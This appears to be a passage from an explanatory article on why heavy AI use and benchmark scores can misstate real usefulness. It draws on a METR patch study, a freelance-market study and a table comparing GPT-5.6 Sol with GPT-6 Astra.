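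Heavy use doesn't prove that AI is useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents' internal token use had grown about 22-fold in six months, but cautioned that this alone didn't measure research progress. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more work. AI may have let clients attempt more ambitious projects, or the clients who ask for AI may have had bigger projects anyway.

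### When work improves and scores stand still

A benchmark can also miss an improvement that people would notice at work. In METR's study of patches, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, a difference small enough to be chance. But METR describes the change between the two as mostly an improvement in code quality. The tests didn't measure this, because a clumsy patch that passes gets full credit. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, although its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

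Broad averages can stay flat as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), score | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, time per task | About 75 minutes | About 40 minutes |

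The Intelligence Index barely rose, while the score on AutomationBench more than doubled. On OSWorld 2.0, the score rose by 7 points and the time per task fell by almost half, which the score doesn't reflect. Better computer use could help with many jobs at once if weak computer use had been limiting them.

These are still benchmark results, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish and simulated the task times. A trial in which people did their own jobs with each model would better show whether the newer one is more useful. It would have to measure both the quality of the finished work and the time it took, and pay people enough to include the tasks they would rather not do without AI.
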